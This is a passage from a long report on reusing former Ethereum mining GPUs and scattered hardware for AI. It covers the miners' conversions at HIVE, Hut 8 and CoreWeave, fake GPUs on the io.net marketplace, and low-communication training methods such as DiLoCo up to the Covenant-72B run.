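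Prices are weak evidence of how many cards changed hands, because miners had stopped buying, and that alone would have lowered prices even if no miner had sold a card. Estimates of the fleet's value also differ widely. D'Aria put it at $10 billion to $20 billion, Luxor's executive at $7.9 billion, and Haig at $5 billion for the hardware that the Merge displaced.

What became of most of the cards is unknown. Kiffer and colleagues could conclude only that at most 88 per cent of Ethereum's hash rate had left mining. On the fleet estimate of 14 to 20 million, that is at most 12 to 18 million GPUs. Many must have gone to gamers, and others into storage. A project could still borrow a card in a gaming PC, but the new owner would have to agree, and the card is now alone on a home connection, whereas it may once have been in a rack with five others.

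Very few mining GPUs went to volunteer computing. Folding@home's total in March 2023 was about 30 petaFLOP/s, which is equivalent to fewer than 18,000 GPUs at the speeds the project assumes, including those of long-standing members. Even if all of these had been former mining cards, they would have made up only 0.15 per cent of 12 million mining GPUs. Owners had spare hardware when it was worth least to them, but they still had to pay for the electricity to run it.

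### Why a mining machine is a poor AI machine

Miners built their machines for a job that needs fast memory on each card and almost nothing else, so they saved money on every other part, including several that AI needs.

Memory capacity is the hardest shortage to fix because memory is built into the card. Ethereum's table took up just over 5 gigabytes when mining ended, so an 8-gigabyte card was enough. The RTX 3060 Ti and 3070, two of the best-value mining cards, have 8 gigabytes each. At 16 bits per parameter, they can hold a language model of at most 4 billion parameters, with no space left for working data. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the card has to store the corrections and their running averages as well as the model. An 8-gigabyte card can therefore train a model of about half a billion parameters at most. The RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes, but it was expensive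 and made up a minority of the fleet.

The next bottleneck is the connection between the card and the motherboard. Graphics cards are designed for a slot with 16 parallel data lanes. Mining cards exchange so little data with the rest of the machine that miners commonly connected each one by a cable with a single lane, which let them attach six or more cards to a cheap motherboard. One lane of the type common in those machines carries about 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 16 for a full slot.

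If six cards each hold a copy of a half-billion-parameter model and must combine their corrections after every step, each card has 1 gigabyte of corrections to share at 16 bits. With the standard sharing method, each card sends and receives about 1.7 gigabytes, which takes at least 1.7 seconds over one lane and about a tenth of a second over 16. A step on a model that small may need less than a second of calculation, so cards connected by one lane would spend most of their time waiting, even though they sit a few centimetres apart.

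Mining rigs also tend to have the cheapest processor that will start the machine, a few gigabytes of main memory and a small drive. In AI work, the processor has to read and prepare the training data and keep the GPUs supplied, and the drive has to hold the data and copies of the model.

The network connection is weaker still. Six cards sharing an ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second cable each get 1/2,400 of the bandwidth that each GPU had in DeepSeek's cluster. According to the *Prospectus* that the AI cloud company CoreWeave published in March 2025, when it first sold shares to the public, connecting 32,000 GPUs in a purpose-built cluster can take 80,000 fibre connections and about 600 miles of fibre, or some 30 metres per GPU.

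Most gaming cards also lack error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs accidentally flipped bits. A flipped bit spoils only one of billions of guesses in mining, but in a training run that lasts weeks, the error can enter the model and spread to every other machine when they combine their updates. This is probably the least serious of the shortcomings, because neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise and software can catch the worst errors. However, miners had often run the memory above its rated speed for years, which may have made errors more likely.

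Software also limits which mining cards are useful for AI. Most AI software uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, but AMD made 45 per cent of the cards in the HiveOS statistics. Older cards from both companies also lack the circuits for multiplying matrices that give newer ones much of their speed in AI work.

An owner can fix some of this by moving the cards into proper servers, which have full-width slots, better processors and faster networking. But the cards' memory stays the same, and the money spent on servers could instead go towards newer chips.

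Old mining machines can still do AI work that fits on one card, such as generating images, transcribing speech, running small language models, or adjusting a small model to a new task. They can also render film frames, which was a common plan among miners before the AI boom. Six 8-gigabyte cards can together run a 20-billion-parameter model if each holds a sixth of its layers. For every word or part of a word, a card passes only about 12 kilobytes to the next, which takes about 12 millionths of a second over a single lane. But the cards work one after another, so most of them are idle unless several users' requests overlap.

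These jobs are loosely coupled, or nearly so. The Merge freed a lot of hardware for such work but very little for training large models.

### HIVE and Hut 8

The Canadian mining company HIVE made the most public attempt to reuse its cards. Right after the Merge it switched to mining Ethereum Classic, according to Blockworks' *Ex-ETH Miner Hive Blockchain Eyes Buying Opportunities Post-Merge*. In 2023 it announced that it was turning 38,000 Nvidia GPUs into a cloud service, and replaced "Blockchain" in its name with "Digital".

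HIVE's chief executive said in Finance Magnates' *HIVE’s Mining Capacity Hits 4 EH/s despite Production Dip in October 2023* that the company had once run about 150,000 GPUs. Even at the start, the plan covered only a quarter of them. These cards were also better than average. BeInCrypto reported that HIVE said it had bought cards with features beyond what mining needed.

The first results were encouraging. CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner Hive Blockchain Touts Privacy of AI Models* (2023) reports that 500 of the cards brought in $230,000 in one quarter, or about $5.10 per card per day, nearly twice what an RTX 3090 earned from Ethereum just before the Merge. Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing* reports that the chief executive, Aydin Kilic, hoped for $15 million a year by the end of 2023 and eventually $100 million. Reaching $100 million with 38,000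 cards would have required each card to earn $7.20 every day of the year.

Kilic also gave the clearest evidence from a miner that the cards alone were not enough. They needed servers with faster processors, more threads and more storage, and HIVE had ordered $6 million worth of them, each holding 10 GPUs and 7.6 terabytes of storage.

Revenue came in much more slowly than Kilic hoped. The company's revenue from this business was $3.4 million in the year to March 2024 and $10 million in the following year (HIVE Digital Technologies, 2025). At the rate the first 500 old mining cards earned, it would have taken about 1,800 cards to bring in that much in the first year and 5,400 in the second. The accounts combine revenue from old and new chips, so the actual numbers of old cards in use were probably lower.

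Revenue nearly doubled again, to $19.5 million, in the year to March 2026, but HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) credits a cluster of new Nvidia H200 chips as well as demand on rental marketplaces. Its cloud then had about 5,500 GPUs in total, so even if none were new, at least 85 per cent of the 38,000 were no longer part of it. In May 2026 HIVE switched on 504 Nvidia B200 chips at a contract price of $2.90 per chip per hour, or about $70 a day. It expects those chips alone to bring in $15 million a year, about 50 per cent more than its whole AI business earned in the year to March 2025.

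Hut 8's history is similar. In August 2022 it installed 180 Nvidia GPUs in British Columbia to mine ether, with plans to use them later for AI or visual effects, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. A year after the Merge, Hut 8 reported quarterly revenue of $4.5 million from high-performance computing, compared with $4.4 million before, so any AI customers it found for the GPUs made no visible difference.

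Hut 8's later AI service uses different hardware. Hut 8 announced that the service had opened with 1,000 H100s in new Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines at a data centre in Chicago. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only after the Merge, so none of them can have mined Ethereum. In June 2025, Hut 8's web page *Compute* listed those 1,000 chips as the company's entire GPU fleet, a count that doesn't include the $30 million worth of GPUs it had bought for mining in 2021.

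### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the usual example of a miner that turned its GPUs to AI. Its founders bought their first GPU in 2016 and mined ether with it. They later filled a garage in New Jersey with GPUs and for a time ran the largest Ethereum mining operation in the United States, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. The Energy Mag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) argues that the end of Ethereum mining turned surplus GPUs into a "launchpad" for the company.

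This is partly true. Runtime's article describes how an acquaintance asked CoreWeave, which had plenty of GPUs, to run the language model behind a text adventure game. Mining cards can do this kind of job, and the founders learned from it that some customers couldn't get affordable GPUs elsewhere. But CoreWeave changed its business before the Merge, in 2019 according to Weiss (2025).

CoreWeave's accounts make it very unlikely that old mining cards form any notable part of its AI fleet. The company closed its mining business in September 2022. Its property and equipment were worth $3.5 billion at the end of 2023 and $11.9 billion a year later, when it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres. In 2022, depreciation on its cloud equipment was about $11 million. CoreWeave then depreciated computers over five years, so the equipment had cost roughly $55 million. Even if the mining business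 had owned equipment that cost the same amount, the total would be less than 1 per cent of the $11.9 billion held at the end of 2024.

That is an inference from accounting figures and could be off by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the industry, likewise describes CoreWeave as buying complete GPU clusters from companies such as Dell. CoreWeave carried over from mining its experience of running GPUs in bulk, its first customers and an early relationship with Nvidia, which helped it get new chips when they were scarce.

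Mining brought in 38 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, less than the 61 per cent given in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). The article divides mining revenue of $9.7 million by a total of $15.8 million, but that total excludes mining, which the prospectus treats as a discontinued business. Adding the two gives total revenue of $25.5 million.

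### Power and buildings

In 2025 and 2026 many mining companies announced that they were moving into AI. Most were Bitcoin miners, whose ASICs can only mine and so can't be reused for AI. They can reuse their land and large grid connections, both of which AI companies are short of.

In June 2024 CoreWeave signed a 12-year deal for 200 megawatts at sites belonging to the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific, which will convert some of its mining infrastructure for the purpose, according to The Block. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, reports that Bitfarms plans to stop mining Bitcoin by 2027 and convert 341 megawatts of capacity to AI data centres. BlockEden.xyz also reports that Hut 8 is leasing out 245 megawatts at a Louisiana campus for 15 years. Hut 8's chief executive told investors that "scaling frontier AI infrastructure is, at its core, a power challenge", according to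 Bitcoin Magazine.

For comparison, the Ethereum network drew about 2.4 gigawatts just before the Merge. A few of these conversions add up to a good fraction of that. But Ethereum's power was spread over homes, garages and small warehouses, and nobody can lease power that scattered to an AI company. The sites that found a second use already had their power in one place.

Even a large mining hall needs a lot of work before it can host AI computing. Miners can tolerate interruptions, so they build cheaply, with little backup power and simple air cooling. HIVE calls its mining sites Tier I, the most basic class of data centre, and is building its AI sites to Tier III, where technicians can maintain any part of the power or cooling without shutting the computers down. *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller, 2026) describes a major refit of a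 32-megawatt mining hall in Boden, with liquid cooling for about 2,000 new GPUs. HIVE is also adding private high-capacity fibre, which mining did not need, at its site in New Brunswick, where it had been mining Bitcoin.

Newer mining sites are closer to what AI requires. Hut 8 says that its 205-megawatt Vega site can supply 180 kilowatts to each rack, 50% more than racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. Vega opened as a Bitcoin mining site, but that much power per rack is useful mainly to a company that wants to keep the option of hosting AI hardware.

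HIVE still earned most of its revenue from mining. In the year to March 2026, AI and other high-performance computing brought in 6.5 per cent of its $298 million revenue.

### Renting out scattered GPUs

Owners without a large site could also move into AI by listing their cards on a rental marketplace. The owner installs a program that reports the machine's hardware, then sets an hourly price. A customer picks a machine and pays to run a job on it, and the marketplace keeps a commission. Kiffer and colleagues mention that some former Ethereum miners did this.

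HIVE rented out part of its fleet in the same way, and its accounts provide some of the few hard figures on the subject. In the first quarter of 2026 its marketplace revenue was about twice as high as a year earlier, but still less than $4.6 million. That was HIVE's total high-performance computing revenue for the quarter, and some of it came from the new H200s and direct contracts. There was demand, but not nearly enough to occupy 38,000 cards, let alone 12 million.

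Many marketplaces advertise the number of GPUs connected to them, which is a much weaker measure because it can be inflated with fake GPUs. One of these marketplaces, io.net, planned to give its own digital token to people who supplied GPUs, and in April 2024 users began faking them. Its founder, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Some users connected virtual GPUs, and others exploited leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on the network's public list.

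The counts from those weeks have almost nothing to do with one another.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| False GPUs that tried to connect, according to Shadid | 1,800,000 |
| Active GPU connections before a security update | 600,000 |
| Machines that io.net said it had verified | 120,000 |
| GPUs on the public list, according to a critic | 11,000 |
| Active GPU connections after the update | 10,000 |
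| GPUs available to rent, according to the same critic | 320 |

The critic was the investor Martin Shkreli, whose figures come from Launchy's newsletter *IO.net Drama*. The figure of 320 leaves out any GPUs that customers were already renting, so it understates the supply. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* gives the figure of 120,000 but reports doubts about that too.

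Some of the connections lost in the fall from 600,000 to 10,000 were genuine. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) explains that suppliers had to restart and update their software after the security change, and that honest ones who hadn't yet done so dropped out too. The real supply was between 10,000 and a few hundred thousand, probably nearer the low end.

Ethereum's pools never had a problem with fake GPUs, because they paid only for shares, which a fake GPU can't produce. The rewards io.net had promised depended partly on hardware being connected, which is far easier to fake than work. A marketplace can give each machine a test that only a real GPU could finish in time, but it has to keep repeating the test. A machine that passes may still be too slow, too poorly connected or too often switched off for the customer's job.

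## Fitting neural-network training to slow connections, 2018 to 2026

Scattered machines can run a finished model fairly easily if each can hold it. Training one is harder, because the machines have to exchange data to keep every change to the model consistent. Since 2018 researchers have made these exchanges much rarer and smaller, though mostly on hardware far better than a home computer.

### One step of ordinary training

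In the usual method, data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. One step goes like this:

1. Each group runs its own share of the training text through its copy and measures the error in the predictions.
2. It works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameter to reduce the error.
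3. The groups average their gradients over the network.
4. Each group applies the same averaged correction, so the copies stay identical.

If θ stands for the parameters, gₘ for the gradient from group m, M for the number of groups and η for the size of the correction, the simplest version of the step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (1/M) × Σ gₘ(θₜ).

Each group has to calculate its next gradient at θₜ₊₁, which it can't compute until the gradients from all the other groups have arrived. A group that updated its model using only its own gradient would soon have a different model from the others, and its later gradients might not suit their copies.

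This is why training over home connections would take 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. With one exchange per step, each taking 8.3 days over a 60-megabit link, the training would take about 5,300 years.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of participants, so recruiting more wouldn't help. The time falls only if participants exchange data less often, send fewer numbers, or use fewer bits for each number.

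### Leela Chess Zero

Some projects avoid the problem because most of their computing happens outside the training step. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that started in 2018, improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. Volunteers' computers download the current neural network, play games with it and upload the records. A central machine trains the network on those games and publishes a new version.

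The workload is loosely coupled because the volunteers' machines never exchange gradients or wait for each other. Each game is in effect a work unit, so if a computer drops out mid-game, the project loses only that game. If the network takes up 50 megabytes and the record of a game 50 kilobytes, a typical desktop connection downloads the network in about 4 seconds and uploads the record in a hundredth of a second.

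The arrangement works well because playing the games takes far more computation than training the network. AlphaZero ran about 800 simulations to choose each move, and each move supplied one position to train on. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 to train the network. Volunteers could therefore do most of the computation, but the central machine still limited how large a network the project could train.

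MLC@Home, a BOINC project, found another easy case. Its volunteers trained many small, separate networks, one to a machine.

The work of training language models can now be divided in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI explains that the machines making the attempts can use a version of the model two to five steps out of date, so they can keep working while a new version downloads. But language models are much larger than chess networks. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is too much for any gaming card, and takes an hour and a half to download over a 92-megabit connection.

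### DeDLOC: one model on volunteers' machines

Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, tackled the harder task of having volunteers train a single model together. Their system, DeDLOC, keeps the ordinary training step but uses a very large number of examples for each one, so the machines exchange data less often. Each machine processes examples at its own speed and adds up its gradients. When the group has processed enough examples in total, the machines average their gradients and take one step. A slow computer contributes fewer examples but doesn't hold up the calculation.

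It could still hold up the exchange, so DeDLOC also divides the work of averaging according to each machine's connection. About twice a minute, the software looks for the arrangement that gives the highest value of

steps per second = the smaller of (examples processed per second / examples per step) and (parameters averaged per second / parameters in the model).

A machine with a fast connection and no GPU might only average other machines' gradients. In a test with eight servers and 16 slower workstations, this arrangement cut the averaging time from 5.7 seconds to 3.0.

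Churn was another problem. In earlier trials with several hundred volunteers, at least one participant had network trouble in most rounds, which was enough to spoil an average that required every machine's contribution. In DeDLOC, machines can average in small groups and then regroup, so a failure affects only one group. Unlike volunteers' machines in BOINC, they also contact each other directly, using methods from internet telephony to get through home routers.

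The team then recruited 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a Bengali language model. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, ranging from the GTX 1060, a mid-range gaming card, to the V100, a data-centre GPU. Some of the computing came from free cloud accounts. The median contribution was about a day and a half of GPU time. Between 15 and 35 devices were usually active at once, and the average device transferred about 7 gigabytes an hour, or 15 megabits per second.

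Training took eight days and ran 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, equivalent to about 14 of those GPUs. Volunteers provided only part of that speed, because the team also rented 16 cloud GPUs. The finished model scored 92.0 per cent at classifying Bengali news articles, against 90.1 per cent for XLM-R, a much larger model trained on 500 data-centre GPUs. XLM-R scored higher on a test of recognising names, by 96.5 to 95.5.

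The Bengali model was unusually easy to train over the internet. It had only 17 million parameters because its design reuses the same parameters in every layer, which reduces the data to send without reducing the calculation. A gradient of that size takes 14 seconds to upload at 39 megabits per second. DeepSeek's model has almost 40,000 times as many parameters. DeDLOC worked on unequal and unreliable machines, but a participant still had to send a full gradient for every step. Any machine that calculated gradients had to hold the whole model, and the organisers had to approve everyone who joined.

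### DiLoCo: many steps between exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the number of exchanges. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and the method adapts an older technique for training on data that has to stay on people's own devices. It works in rounds:

1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model, θ_old.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data, and ends with θₘ.
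3. Each node sends the difference between the two, θ_old − θₘ.
4. The nodes average these differences to get Δ.
5. They make an outer update, which treats Δ as if it were one large gradient, and start the next round from the result.

The outer update also has momentum, a running total v of earlier changes, which keeps the model moving in directions that successive rounds agree on:

v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

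θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 10, and two nodes move it to 8 and 9. The average difference is 1.5. With η at 0.7, as in the original experiments, the new value is about 8.0, whereas averaging the two copies would give 8.5. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly.

A difference contains as many numbers as a gradient, but the nodes send it only once every H steps, so setting H to 500 cuts traffic by a factor of 500. The table gives the connection speed that *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) calculates for a model of DeepSeek's size with 20-second steps.

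| Exchange takes place | Gigabits per second for chips to be busy half the time | Gigabits per second for chips to be busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 324 | 687 |
| Every 10 steps | 49 | 391 |
| Every 100 steps | 4.3 | 72 |
| Every 300 steps | 1.7 | 28 |

Two data centres can easily arrange a link of 1.7 gigabits per second, but that is more than 40 times the typical desktop upload speed.

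In the main 2023 experiment, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging updates every 500 steps (H = 500). DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

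### The replication across two continents

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the DiLoCo experiment at Prime Intellect, a company that develops training over the internet. Their eight nodes reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary training. DiLoCo was clearly behind halfway through the 88,000 steps and caught up only at the end. The nodes in the original experiment caught up sooner, possibly because they started from a partly trained model.

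The team also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes in Canada, Finland and two American states. The connections between them carried 127 to 935 megabits per second, the range of ordinary home and office broadband. Each node trained alone for 500 steps of about 8 seconds each, or 67.5 minutes. The nodes then spent about 5 minutes exchanging the changes to their weights, so communication took 6.9 per cent of the time. If they had made the same exchange after every step, their GPUs would have been idle 97 per cent of the time.

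The long gaps between exchanges reduced the model's quality. In separate tests of the same model, perplexity was 10.52 with ordinary training, 10.76 with an exchange every 125 steps and 11.14 with one every 500. At the speeds of the intercontinental run, exchanging every 125 steps would have taken up 23 per cent of the training time.

Each node in that run was a server with eight H100s. The experiment showed that ordinary internet connections could link well-equipped sites, but it did not establish whether home computers could replace the servers.

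### The cost of adding copies

DiLoCo's weakness is that each additional copy of the model helps less. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 15.02 with eight copies, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Every copy did the same amount of work, so training with 64 copies took eight times as much computation as training with eight, for almost no gain.

Those models were tiny by present standards, and the harm is smaller in larger ones. Charles and colleagues compared ordinary training with DiLoCo, which exchanged updates every 30 steps, on the same total amount of data. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the loss, a measure of error equal to the logarithm of perplexity.

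| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

With two copies of the model, DiLoCo overtakes ordinary training at a few billion parameters. The results for four copies are less encouraging than the researchers' summary suggests. The curves they fitted to the smaller models imply that four copies should have matched ordinary training before 10 billion parameters, but at that size four copies still did worse, by a slightly wider margin than at 4 billion. The researchers predicted the training settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them, which may explain the shortfall.

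A small increase in loss can be expensive to make up. Charles and colleagues summarise their results in a formula for the loss L with N parameters and M copies:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118 to cancel the effect of more copies. Larger models also need proportionally more data, so computation grows with the square of N, or as M^0.236. Eight copies therefore need about 1.6 times as much computation as one, and 10,000 copies would need nearly 9 times as much. Epoch AI used the same experiments to estimate increases of 1.5 times for eight copies and 6 times for 10,000. Both figures for 10,000 copies are very uncertain because the experiments stopped at eight. A project with plenty of donated hardware could bear an increase of that size, but it would be a serious problem for one that pays for its electricity.

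### Training without waiting

Under the original method, all the nodes stop training to exchange updates, and the slowest connection determines how long they stop. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of a few layers and had the nodes exchange one fragment at a time. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives, each node merges it with its own. The merged fragment is a few steps out of date, but a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. A latency of 35 milliseconds therefore does not matter, because a message can take as long as several training steps to arrive.

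All the nodes still had to keep to the same schedule, so one breakdown could stop the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. Each node sends fragments to a central program, the syncer, which can go ahead once a single node has reported. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It then averages what has arrived, giving each node a weight of

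tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken).

A node that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24 million. One that processed 12 million in 12 steps gets 12 million, and one that took 24 steps to process 12 million gets 6 million. A node that drops out gets a weight of zero and catches up from another node's copy when it returns.

The team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips did useful work 58 per cent of the time, while eight decoupled nodes did so 88 per cent of the time. (The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent, the result for ordinary training that cannot continue on fewer chips.) The 5-billion-parameter model's average score on text tests was practically the same under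 both methods, at 69.8 and 69.7 per cent.

Two other tests are directly relevant to pooling spare hardware. In one, the team mixed two types of Google's AI chips whose speeds differed by 18 per cent and added some random variation. When every exchange had to wait for all eight nodes, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Without the wait, they did so 100 per cent of the time, and the model was about as good, provided the syncer made its short pause for late arrivals. In the other test, the team started with four nodes and at times raised the number to 16, as a project might if it could borrow machines at night. This shortened training by 38 per cent, out of a possible 50 per cent. Ordinary training with the same extra machines was shortened by 20 per cent.

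Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. The links were 50 to 130 times as fast as a typical desktop's upload connection, and the nodes were parts of Google's own data centres, so Google could trust them.

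Decoupling handles churn and uneven speeds, but adding copies of the model can still make the result worse. When the number of nodes rose from eight to 16, with no failures, a small model kept its score on text, but its score on tests with images fell from 37.6 to 33.6 per cent. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce such losses. It also acknowledges that Acker and colleagues got worse models from their own version of DiLoCo in 2025 than from ordinary training.

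### Compressing the updates

The nodes can also make each exchange smaller, either by rounding the numbers to fewer bits (quantisation) or by sending only some of them, usually the largest (sparsification). Both methods discard information. Error feedback recovers much of it by having each node keep what it failed to send and add it to the next update:

1. Add the leftover from last time to the new update.
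2. Compress the sum and send it.
3. Subtract what was sent from the sum, and store the rest as the new leftover.

Suppose a parameter needs a change of 0.4 in every round, but the node can send only whole numbers. Without error feedback, the node rounds 0.4 to 0 every time and the parameter never moves. Error feedback makes the node store the unsent 0.4 and add it to the next round's change. The total is then 0.8, so the node sends 1 and stores −0.2. Over five rounds it sends 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to the required 2.0. The parameter gets the right change a little late, and the node needs extra memory to store the rounding errors.

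Quantisation to 4 bits seems to work even without this correction. Streaming DiLoCo combines 4-bit updates with an exchange every 100 steps. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this cut the data exchanged 400-fold, from 441 terabytes to 1.1, with no loss of quality. The researchers calculated that training over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 0.88 hours, compared with 109 hours for ordinary training and 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth.

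Going below 4 bits is much harder. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09 per cent compared with 16-bit ones. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32 per cent and at 1 bit by 83 per cent, which made the models useless. They suggest that more advanced compression could do better.

The evidence on sparsification is mixed. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, leaving out values did significantly more harm than rounding them, especially when the omitted values were chosen at random. But SparseLoCo, a later method that combines sparsification with quantisation, worked well enough for a public training run of a 72-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the values at 4 bits, instead of all of them at 8, would allow a model eight times as large over the same connection. That is somewhat optimistic, because the receiver also has to know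 which values were sent. A simple map with one bit per parameter would reduce the gain from eightfold to fourfold.

Together these methods cut the communication time in the 5,000-year example to about 16 months. Exchanging every 500 steps divides the time by 500, and using 4 bits instead of 32 divides it by another 8. The communication would mostly overlap with the calculation. Sixteen months is still long for a training run, since companies rarely let one go on for more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Bandwidth alone no longer rules the project out, but nobody has tried these settings on a model that large with thousands of copies, and the extra computation could be considerable.

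Memory limits the size of the model that participants can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, each participant would need almost 11 terabytes to train a model of 671 billion parameters. DiLoCo increases this requirement because each node also has to store a copy of the parameters from the start of the round and the momentum of the outer update. These add two thirds to the memory used by the parameters and the ordinary optimizer state. A node can keep most of the extra data in main memory, but the rest of the model still has to fit on the GPU.

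### Splitting the model across machines

If a model is too large for one node, several nodes can each hold a part of it. Epoch AI describes three ways to divide it.

In tensor parallelism, the machines share the multiplications within each layer and combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Epoch AI's formula for the resulting delay per step is 4 × number of layers × latency. For a model with 120 layers, the delay is about 4 milliseconds in a data centre with a latency of 9 microseconds, but it would be about 17 seconds over home connections with a latency of 35 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time needed to transmit the data itself.

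Pipeline parallelism is better suited to the internet. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next machine, and corrections travel back along the chain. The operators split each batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another to keep the machines busy.

The third way, expert parallelism, works only for models that send each token through a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Different machines can hold different experts, but each layer has to route tokens to the right machines and collect the results.

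Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that small devices can take part because one layer of Llama 3 70B needs only about 2 gigabytes. Long works for Pluralis Research, a company that trains models this way. The 2-gigabyte figure covers only the parameters, and training the layer takes about eight times as much memory, or 16 gigabytes. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes could handle that, but the 8-gigabyte cards that many miners used would have to move data in and out of main memory.

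Traffic depends on the model's width, which is the number of values it passes from layer to layer for each token. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so communication takes a smaller share of the time in wider models. SWARM, a pipeline system that Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, used this effect along with compression. According to Long, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit connections took about twice as long as it would have over fast links.

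That is not enough for typical home connections. Llama 3 70B passes on 8,192 values per token, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a machine in the middle of the chain sends 67 megabytes forward and later sends 67 megabytes of corrections back. The two transfers take 28 seconds in total at 39 megabits per second. A card that sustains 30 trillion FLOP/s needs only 0.7 seconds to compute one layer, so it would be idle 97 per cent of the time.

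In 2025 Pluralis found a way to confine these values to a small set of combinations, which cut the traffic up to 100-fold, according to Epoch AI. In the same example, the transfer would then take 0.3 seconds, less time than the calculation takes. Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

Splitting a model across machines makes churn a bigger problem, because a machine that leaves takes part of the model with it. SWARM gives the same layers to several machines and reroutes work when one fails, which uses part of the pooled memory for duplicates. Checking results is also harder, because a faulty result from one machine affects everything that later machines calculate from it.

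Projects can combine the approaches by splitting each copy of the model across a group of machines and using DiLoCo between the groups. DiLoCoX, described in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025), does this, compressing the updates and sending them while the machines keep calculating. Its developers used it to train a model with 107 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest model in the DiLoCo tests by Charles and colleagues. They designed it for clusters joined by slow links, where each participant contributes far more memory than a gaming PC has.

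## Training runs with outside contributors, 2024 to 2026

Most tests of low-communication training used machines that one team controlled, but from 2024 a few projects tried it on machines supplied by outsiders. The largest, Covenant-72B, produced a language model that performed about as well as some models other organisations had trained in data centres. Participants didn't need approval to join, but each needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which is far more powerful than any home computer.

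A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and about four operations in the backward pass. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly half the limit of 10^24 FLOP on training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

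In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared the model with two others trained over the internet and three trained in data centres. The last column of the table shows each model's average score on the seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | 57.7% |
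| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^23 | 61.3% |
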